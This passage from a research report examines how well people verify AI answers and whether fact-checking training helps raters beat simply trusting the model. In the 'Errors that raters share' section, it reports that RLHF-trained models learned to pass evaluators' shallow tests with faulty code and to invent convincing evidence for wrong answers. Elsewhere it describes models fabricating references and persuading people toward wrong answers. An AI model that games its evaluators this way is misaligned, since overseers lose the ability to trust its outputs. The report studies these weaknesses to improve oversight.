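This kind of procedure is plausible but untested. Colson and Ballard acknowledge that theirs requires time, subject knowledge and access to sources, and that it could lead to excessive checking or unnecessary distrust. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (2026) describes teaching a similar sentence-by-sentence method to 18 health care staff. The study had no control group and did not measure whether the participants' citations were accurate.

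### Missing and misleading citations

An AI system can cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. Overseers can easily detect the first mistake by searching for the source, but they have to read the source to detect the second.

Chelli and colleagues asked three AI models for references for systematic reviews of research and measured how many were invented. According to *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references, GPT-3.5 39.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. All three models are now several generations old, so these rates don't show how often the systems of 2026 invent references.

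Systems that search the web can link to pages they have just retrieved, which should make invented sources rarer. But Colson and Ballard point out that a retrieved page may be irrelevant or out of date, or the model may misinterpret it. Unsupported claims may therefore be the more important problem with these systems, and a working link can make them harder to notice.

The link may also lead to someone else's account of the evidence. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a class exercise about a study that supposedly showed that chocolate improves memory. The AI system linked to a news site's report, which linked to the study. The study's published highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. Caulfield notes that AI systems very often link to a page about a study instead of the study itself, so a rater who stops at the first page may be checking one summary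 against another.

*The Verification Gap* asked respondents to imagine finding one fabricated reference in AI-generated content. Over half (54.2%) said they would continue using the content, and only 26.5% said they would verify everything else in it. An invented reference is a good reason to check the rest, because whatever led the model to invent it may have affected other references.

### Second opinions that are not independent

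Agreement between two sources is strong evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 out of 100 true-or-false questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 questions and be wrong on one of those, so an agreed answer has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. But if the second chatbot repeats six of the first one's ten errors, they will agree on 92 questions and be wrong on six. An agreed answer then has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, not much better than the 10% for one chatbot alone.

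Models from different companies probably share many errors because the companies train them on much of the same text. Versions of one model should share even more. Google's AI search mode runs on Gemini, so someone who uses it to check a Gemini answer may just be reading another Gemini answer. A web page written with a chatbot could create the same problem, which would be harder to notice.

Pages written by people can also depend on one another. Colson and Ballard warn that sources may agree because they share evidence or biases. If three articles rely on one study, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the rater should look for the study.

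Another disadvantage of pasting a doubtful claim into a second chatbot is that the model may accept the claim and build on it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 clinical cases, each containing one false detail. The models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their responses, depending on the model and the instructions. Instructions intended to prevent this reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Newer models may do better, but a neutral question still seems safer than one that contains the doubtful claim.

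Asking the same model again is an even less independent check, but many people do it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments about spotting AI errors described some form of verification. Of these, 70% involved other sources and 30% involved the same model, with students repeating their question, asking for sources or asking how confident the model was.

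Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing. HealthDay's *AI Gets a D When Judging Scientific Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sometimes alternated between "true" and "false" when researchers repeated exactly the same question. A consistent verdict is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### How educators have adapted their lessons

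The Digital Inquiry Group has applied lateral reading to chatbots. In its lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, pupils learn how chatbots produce information and then use other sources to investigate a chatbot's claims. The lesson is part of a collection for middle and high schools that the group launched with a civics education organisation, according to iCivics' *New Collection of Resources Teaches Students How to Verify Online Information* (2024). Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* is a similar 60-minute lesson from Stanford that also covers how to prompt AI systems for better information.

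Neither lesson seems to have a published evaluation. The Digital Inquiry Group's list of its own research included no study of chatbots as of April 2025.

Caulfield has changed his method more. For two years after ChatGPT appeared, he told people who wanted a version of SIFT for AI that the existing one would do. In March 2025 he developed Deep Background, a long prompt that makes a chatbot look for conflicting sources and sort the evidence. He then began revising SIFT itself. The 2026 draft has four steps:

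1. **Stop and get it in.** Enter the claim into an AI system without worrying about the perfect prompt.
2. **Investigate the evidence.** Ask follow-up questions about the evidence, such as what there is for and against the claim.
3. **Find better sources.** Ask for sources suited to the task and for information about any that are unfamiliar.
4. **Track it down.** Open the cited pages and verify that the AI system has presented them accurately.

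Caulfield based the second step on more than a thousand tests of Google's AI search mode, which he scored with an automated rater he had built. He reports in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* that almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answer. His example is a social media post blaming the bowling company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. The first answer largely repeated the post's argument. When he asked for evidence on both sides, the system added that one busy Saturday could earn a bowling centre about $60,000, compared with $50,000 from a league's 36-week season. Many of the citations were to Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it.

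The new routine suits Caulfield's purpose better than a rater's. He uses an AI system to investigate claims from elsewhere, whereas a rater is investigating the AI system's own claims. For the rater, the first two steps would mean asking one AI system about the work of another, or even about its own work, with the loss of independence that involves. The fourth step is the most useful, and Caulfield's own summary of it is "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM." ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.)

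Relying on an AI system for checking may also do little to improve people's own judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people became more accurate while a chatbot was helping them, but that their unaided accuracy immediately after using it declined steadily over four weeks.

Caulfield says he lacks the resources to test his draft, but his experience with the original SIFT suggests how much teaching a new version might need. The best courses he has seen took about seven hours, including a lot of practice, though he has also seen strong results from two 45-minute sessions. He was never surprised when studies that showed people the SIFT graphic for a couple of minutes found no effect.

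### Trials of lessons about chatbots

Researchers began publishing trials of lessons about chatbots in 2025 and 2026. The trials covered skills related to fact-checking, such as judging an answer by its content or deciding which questions to ask. No trial seems to have taught people to check answers against outside sources and then measured whether they caught more errors.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports the trial closest to a rater's task. The trial randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a general description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained its limitations and how to use it wisely. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. All the students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles. Half the solutions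 were wrong, and the longer text did not reduce students' over-reliance on them.

| | General description | Text on ChatGPT's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Correct decisions about whether to use the solution | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The fall in false acceptances could have been due to chance, but false rejections nearly doubled, a statistically significant increase. The text seems to have made the students more sceptical in general without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With so few students, the exact figures are unreliable. The students had no outside source to consult, so the trial did not test whether lessons in searching help.

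A longer lesson with practice worked better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots fail, where they practised evaluating answers and revising prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem, and half the prompts left out important information.

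Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also varied more with the quality of the prompt, which suggests better discernment. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

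Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. They did not teach pupils to verify facts with external sources, which they name as a separate skill.

Two other experiments measured attitudes instead of accuracy. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) randomly assigned 42 university students to three ways of using a small, error-prone model during a course. One group had to think through each task before consulting the model, another had to evaluate its output against course materials, and the third could use it freely. By the end, the first group rated the model's credibility at 5.65, the second at 6.22 and the third at 6.60. Only the first and third groups differed significantly.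 Lower trust may have been appropriate for such a weak model, but the study can't show whether students became better at recognising its mistakes.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested brief lessons on which health questions are risky to ask a chatbot. They analysed responses from 592 Australian adults without university degrees, randomly assigned to an animation, a set of images or no lesson. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask risky questions, such as whether their symptoms required a doctor, averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 without a lesson. Their intention to ask safer questions hardly differed. The lessons made people more selective about what to ask, but a rater has to judge answers to risky questions too.

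Two studies at Spanish universities report that training encouraged a more critical attitude. Bravo-Duarte, Villajos and Soriano (2026), in *FOURCHAT*, compared 111 trained students with 39 others and linked digital responsibility to less trust in AI and more checking. UOC's *AI training leads to its critical use* describes a study of nearly 1,000 students in which activities with generative AI promoted greater rigour and awareness. Neither study shows that the students' verdicts improved.

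Asking people about their attitudes to AI is a poor substitute for testing their performance. In Clerc and colleagues' trial, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems.

### Answers that nobody can look up

Searching helps little in checking an original argument, new code or a new mathematical result, although a rater can still look up individual facts within them.

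To check original reasoning, a rater has to follow the steps. In Puppart and Aru's puzzles, for example, students could find the mistakes only by working through the solutions. The model's own explanation may not help. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that most explanations don't let people verify the answer. If checking is too difficult, people may go by whether the answer feels right. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described relying on intuition or common sense, particularly when they couldn't check an external source.

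A rater can check code by running it on cases where the correct result is known, though code that passes every test can still fail on a case that nobody tried. The documentation can confirm that a command exists and behaves as described in the answer, but not that the whole program works.

Some new mathematics can be checked much more strictly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities certified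 it as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks. They did not need to know whether Claude was generally reliable or what other sources said about the conjecture. However, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so people still have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

Lateral reading became useful once experts had checked the proof. Anyone can now look up who checked it and what they concluded, without understanding the proof itself. But an overseer who had to judge it on the day of its release would have had no expert verdict to look up.

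## How well people judge persuasive AI answers, compared with trusting the model

Accepting every answer a model gives takes no time or skill. If the model is right 75% of the time, anyone who always accepts its answers is also right 75% of the time. This figure is the deference baseline. An overseer who checks the answers but scores below it has made the results worse.

### What it takes to beat the model

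Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that a rater who rejects the model's answer chooses the other one. Let p be the probability that the model is right, r the share of right answers that the rater rejects, and c the share of wrong answers that the rater catches. The rater can reach the correct answer by accepting a right one, which happens with probability p(1 − r), or by catching a wrong one, which happens with probability (1 − p)c. Together these give:

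accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

A rater who accepts everything has an accuracy of p. To do better, a rater needs p − pr + (1 − p)c to be greater than p, so (1 − p)c must be greater than pr. Dividing both sides by r(1 − p) gives:

c/r > p/(1 − p)

If the model is right 75% of the time, a rater does better than trusting it only by catching wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which he or she rejects right ones (0.75/0.25). If the model is right 95% of the time, the rater has to catch wrong answers at more than 19 times that rate (0.95/0.05). A rater who catches 80% of wrong answers must therefore reject fewer than about 27% of right ones in the first case, and fewer than about 4% in the second.

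Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the answers the rater rejects must be wrong. This becomes harder as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to find and more right ones to reject by mistake. Even the discerning rater from the earlier example, who caught 20 of 25 wrong answers and rejected only five of 75 right ones, has a ratio of 12. When the model is right 75% of the time, that rater scores 15 percentage points higher than someone who accepts every answer. But if the model were right 95% of the time, the same rater would score 92.7% and do better by accepting everything.

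The task is even harder when there are more than two possible answers, because a rater who correctly rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

### The cost of suspicion

By the same arithmetic, a training course changes a rater's accuracy by (1 − p) times the increase in c, minus p times the increase in r. The table shows the effect of three courses, in percentage points. The first two are invented, and the third uses the changes that Puppart and Aru measured when Estonian students read a text about ChatGPT's limits.

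| Effect of the course | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 20 points more wrong answers, rejects 5 points more right ones | +1.3 | −3.8 |
| Catches 10 points more wrong answers, rejects 10 points more right ones | −5.0 | −9.0 |
| Catches 7.2 points more wrong answers, rejects 17.7 points more right ones | −11.5 | −16.5 |

As the model improves, the first course goes from helping slightly to doing a larger amount of harm, even though it teaches some discernment, and the harm from the second course, which teaches only general scepticism, nearly doubles. A developer could therefore test a course on one model, find that it works, and make the ratings worse by using it on the next model.

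The baseline assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which isn't always true. If accepting a wrong answer about medicine does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls by a factor of ten, from 19 to 1.9 for a model that is right 95% of the time.

A rater who falls short of the baseline can still be useful. If a rater catches 80% of the better model's wrong answers and rejects 20% of its right ones, about 17% of the rejected answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. These rejections would make poor final verdicts, but they would help a developer decide which answers to send to an expert. A rater who accepts everything gives the developer no information about where the errors are.

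### An influential success, and a simple explanation for it

In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants who chatted with a model before answering four-choice questions scored higher than the model alone. On the exam questions, participants averaged 75.4%. The model scored 57.2% when the researchers just asked it for an answer, and 65.6% when they had it reason through each question 20 times and kept the best attempt. On the questions about long stories, participants averaged 76.8%, compared with 59.2% and 66.9% for the model using the same two methods.

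The participants thought cross-examination helped. They asked for specific facts before asking about the whole question, put each possible answer to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether its replies stayed the same. But they accepted some plausible-sounding false claims because they knew little about the subject and could not look anything up. On exam questions where their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

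Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that something simpler than cross-examination explained the success. They obtained the original transcripts, and a shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), gives the details of their analysis. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, and it was lower when they had restarted the conversation at least once. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not in the story questions.

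Participants may have had longer conversations about harder questions, so these figures don't show that questioning the model did harm, though they give no sign that it helped either. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

By a rough calculation, people could have come close to the published score by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, without judging any of its arguments. People working alone got 57.2% of the exam questions right, the same score as the model. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, with a one in four chance of being right, they must have known about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the model's answers to the other 57% of questions, and the model had been right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored 75.6%. They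 actually scored 75.4% with the model's help. The 75.6% estimate is probably too high, because the questions people don't know are probably harder than average for the model too.

This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. It does not help an overseer tell whether an unfamiliar answer is right, which is the skill overseers need most as models improve.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

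Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would help little. They gave 192 people from Prolific four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question and had no other sources. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

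Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. But they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time, and the difference was statistically significant. The half of participants who had also read AI-written arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate, scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others.

The published figures give an estimated ratio of about 2.1 for these people, below the required 3. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each person, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of them, a catch rate of about 38%. To score 71% overall, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

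Even this may overstate their skill. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so the participants only had to agree with it. In another 12, people had pressed the wrong button, already known the answer, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or both.

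Those 40 cases show that some untrained people can detect errors by careful questioning. It is less clear whether the skill will stay useful. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail with a model that is consistently wrong or can hide its mistakes.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment was much closer to fact-checking. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. Participants first estimated which answer was right, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

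Half of the participants also received a list of six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list for a Lojban translation, for example, suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two words that the choice depended on.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer, then researched | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw the AI's answer and its research questions, then researched | 73% | 6 points |
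| Researched without seeing the AI's answer (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting the AI's answer every time | 75% | – |

After about 16 hours of research each, the participants did no better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. The AI-written questions did not help. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received them did slightly but significantly worse than the others, though this difference disappeared in the second wave. Experts reviewed the lists of questions for the answers the model got wrong and judged that only 39% of the questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

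Paying for correct answers made no obvious difference either. In the second wave, participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but those who saw only the AI's answer averaged 74% in both waves. Panizza and colleagues' much smaller bonus did raise accuracy, perhaps because their participants spent only about half a minute on each post. People who already spend 20 minutes on a question may need something other than an incentive.

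### Confirmation bias or reasonable trust

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants expected the model to be right, and may have treated support for any part of its explanation as support for its conclusion.

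Rising confidence does not prove bias, however. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who searches and finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to about 81% (0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81), even if the answer is one of the wrong ones that the search failed to expose.

Some participants clearly gave too much weight to a fruitless search. After following all the AI's suggestions, one reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt almost able to give the wrong answer a probability of 100%. Another found a legal question too difficult to understand and sided with the AI because it was usually right. That is a sensible choice for someone who can't make sense of the evidence, but it adds no information beyond the model's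 answer.

Participants' confidence moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some discernment, but not enough to do better than trusting the model, which was right three times in four.

Ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who saw the answers. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 questions right (90% and 88%), more than anyone who had seen the answers, while two others got only 24 and 28. Seeing the model's answers seems to have pulled nearly everyone's score towards the model's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones.

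Ten people are too few to be confident of this, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. The two high scorers might have done just as well after seeing the AI's answers. But a developer could easily test this by having raters record their own judgment before seeing the model's.

Such judgments would be useful even from average raters. If a person's errors in this experiment were unrelated to the model's, an answer that both chose would be right about 89% of the time, and the developer could send the disagreements to an expert. The benefit would be smaller if the person and the model tended to make the same mistakes, as two chatbots do.

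### What the research experiment leaves open

These results are a poor guide to how trained overseers would perform, because none of the 106 participants had learned fact-checkers' methods. A list of suggested research questions is also very different from training, since it does not teach anyone to word a search neutrally, skip a weak result, find out who wrote a page or recognise when a source fails to address the claim. Participants in Aslett and colleagues' study also searched without training, and they became more likely to believe false articles.

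The subjects were difficult as well. The researchers and their experts had rewritten existing questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine. Checking sources is of limited use for a question about how the rules of evidence apply to an invented case, because someone who finds an excellent law website still has to understand the law. Training in searching might therefore have added little on these questions, though it could help more with the ordinary factual claims that make up much of a rater's work.

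Both models date from 2023. Newer models would probably get more of these questions right, which would raise the baseline. Their remaining mistakes might also be harder to find. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested, and that experts might show less bias than laypeople.

### Professionals who trust too much or too little

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first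 ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had years of training in the judgment they were making and had the evidence in front of them. A short course in checking sources is unlikely to protect raters better than that experience protected the radiologists. The experiment may exaggerate the effect because its first ten suggestions were all correct, but a rater who has just approved many good answers in a row is in a similar position.

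According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check. The AI's explanations do not consistently help, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This fits Recchia and colleagues' results, since their participants had to check long explanations of difficult subjects.

Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians would have done much better by copying the model's work, so any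 course that made them warier of it would have been counterproductive.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured both kinds of error in education experts who reviewed a system that uses three AI agents to rate teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. On a simple accept-or-reject decision, that ratio would be high enough for their judgments to beat trusting a system that is right 75% of the time, but far too low for one that is right 95% of the time. The experts also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating, much as the students who searched well still misjudged a website.

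### When a model argues for the wrong answer

Unlike the studies above, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model tries to persuade people. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. They knew the partner's advice might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

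People working alone got 70.2% right. With Claude arguing for the right answer they got 82.4%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one they got 55.1%. Human partners, who earned money for persuading people, shifted accuracy less in both directions. The quiz takers therefore caught 55% of Claude's wrong answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones, which gives a ratio of 3.1. (A separate measure in the same paper, of how often people chose the answer that Claude recommended, puts the ratio nearer to five.)

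| People judging the AI | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues' participants, questioning GPT-3.5 | 38% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 18% | 3.1 |
| Education experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Needed if the AI is right 75% of the time | – | – | more than 3 |
| Needed if the AI is right 95% of the time | – | – | more than 19 |

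The ratios are only roughly comparable, and they can change. People who expect few errors reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. If they keep only the rejections they are surest of, r will usually fall faster than c, so the ratio will rise. A course for raters of a very accurate model should therefore teach them to reject an answer only when they find good evidence against it. Feeling uneasy about an answer, or failing to find support for it in two minutes, will not be a reliable enough reason to reject it.

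Some of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became more discerning without any training. Over the ten questions, their willingness to follow Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points a question when it was arguing for the wrong answer, but hardly changed when it was arguing for the right one. But after people had held firmly to a correct answer against Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. Their caution was appropriate because half of that later advice was likely to be wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same caution would have led them to reject correct answers.

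### Does persuasiveness cost accuracy?

Current models can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and several groups of people could change British adults' views on political issues. Even elite debaters, including four world champions, were less persuasive than the AI by 4.6 percentage points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

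The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

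Liu and colleagues instead suggest that Claude expressed more conviction, using words such as "completely" and "totally". But when Hackenburg and colleagues tested this, their AI systems used fewer such words than people did. The number of claims therefore seems the better explanation for longer conversations, though confident wording may matter more in a short quiz.

The most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, although persuasive answers are not necessarily less accurate. The paper covers nearly 77,000 people and 466,769 AI claims, 81% of which were more accurate than not. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence persuaded people most, but it lowered one GPT-4o version's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. A model, prompt and training method chosen for maximum persuasion would have made about 22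 claims per conversation, with 30% inaccurate, while the average was about six claims, with 16% inaccurate.

The errors seem to have been a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The later experiments are consistent with this, since some of the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. A developer can therefore try to make a model both convincing and accurate, but cannot rely on its audience to notice if the attempt fails. The inaccuracy of a partner's claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people in these conversations felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

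These people had come to discuss politics, not to check facts, so raters would presumably be more alert. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months, but that fading matters less for raters because they give their verdicts immediately.

A large number of claims is a practical problem for anyone who checks them one at a time. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' participants, a rater would need about an hour and a half to check the 37 claims in one conversation. Ranking the claims by importance makes the job manageable, but the rater still has to leave most of them unchecked and resist treating the number of claims as a reason to believe the conclusion.

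### Errors that raters share

The deference baseline counts every mistake equally, but a developer who trains a model on the ratings should worry much more about some mistakes than others. Suppose raters compare right answers with wrong ones and choose the wrong one 20% of the time. If these mistakes are random, because raters are tired or click the wrong button, they still choose the right answer in 80% of comparisons, whatever the answers look like. With enough comparisons, the reward model can learn that right answers are better.

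If raters make the same number of mistakes but always choose the wrong answer when it has more references, the reward model can learn to score references highly. Training will then make the model add more references, including to wrong answers. The raters' error rate will rise above 20%, because they will see more of the answers they misjudge. Hiring more raters with the same habit would only teach the reward model the mistake more reliably.

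Raters may well have this habit. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers took dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible or relevant. The historians who praised the references on the American College of Pediatricians' website made a similar mistake.

Wen and colleagues showed how training can exploit shared weaknesses. They paid 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions to judge a model's answers about long texts, allowing three minutes per answer. They also paid ten students to judge computer programs, allowing ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted before and after the researchers trained the models with RLHF.

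| Task | False acceptances before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Computer programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the first task, people's overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators became less accurate, depending on the task, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

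The programs are the clearest example of a shared error. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. On the reading questions, training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and the evidence it invented or selected more convincing. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the main cause.

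The models were small, and the evaluators had not learned fact-checkers' methods. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with trained evaluators or with the leading models of 2026.

Researchers have measured shared errors better in AI judges than in human ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models chose the better of two answers. They were right 89% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 90%. If their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the majority vote was no better than the average judge. Human raters may share more or fewer errors than these models. A developer could find out by giving many raters the same answers and checking whether they misjudge the same ones.

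Training raters in fact-checkers' methods could help more than its effect on average accuracy suggests if it removes an error most raters share. If raters open references instead of counting them, a model can no longer win approval just by adding more of them. But a course gives all raters the same routine, and a model trained on their approval could learn what that routine misses. If every rater checks only the most important claim in an answer, for example, training on their approval would do little to make the other claims accurate.

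## Training compared with AI assistance, debate, selection and panels

A developer can try to improve ratings without training raters. It can give them an AI tool that gathers evidence, have AI systems argue opposite sides for them, hire only the best applicants, or put each question to several people. Training is worthwhile only if it adds to what these methods achieve or achieves the same for less money.

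### How developers train raters now

In published studies, raters mostly learn the rules of a task, not how to find out whether a statement is true. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study read a short tutorial and had to answer every question correctly in a comprehension quiz, which gave immediate feedback, before they could start. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluates AI feedback on writing, raters studied detailed instructions and examples, then took a qualifying quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. After each batch, the researchers checked how often raters agreed and how long they spent on each story, and had other people redo about 360 responses by raters who failed these checks. *TRACER* (2026) describes a team of ten annotators, each with about a year's experience, and a reviewer who checked a random sample of their work.

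Training can also take much longer. According to *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training before they scored 90% on exams with new material. This training was the project's largest cost. Annotators also earned a $5 bonus when all the tasks in a set reached 90% accuracy. Reviewers earned $15 to $35 a set, with more for correcting less accurate work, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

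To establish the right answers for their study, Jain and colleagues used Google's pool of raters trained specifically to verify facts. Three raters judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The study therefore can't show how accurate the trained raters were, although the researchers reviewed some verdicts and found them very accurate.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to a fact-checking course and then measured their accuracy on AI outputs. The best available substitute is Jain and colleagues' data on ordinary raters, which let them compare the effect of practice with the effect of AI assistance.

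### Sending people the sentences they judge best

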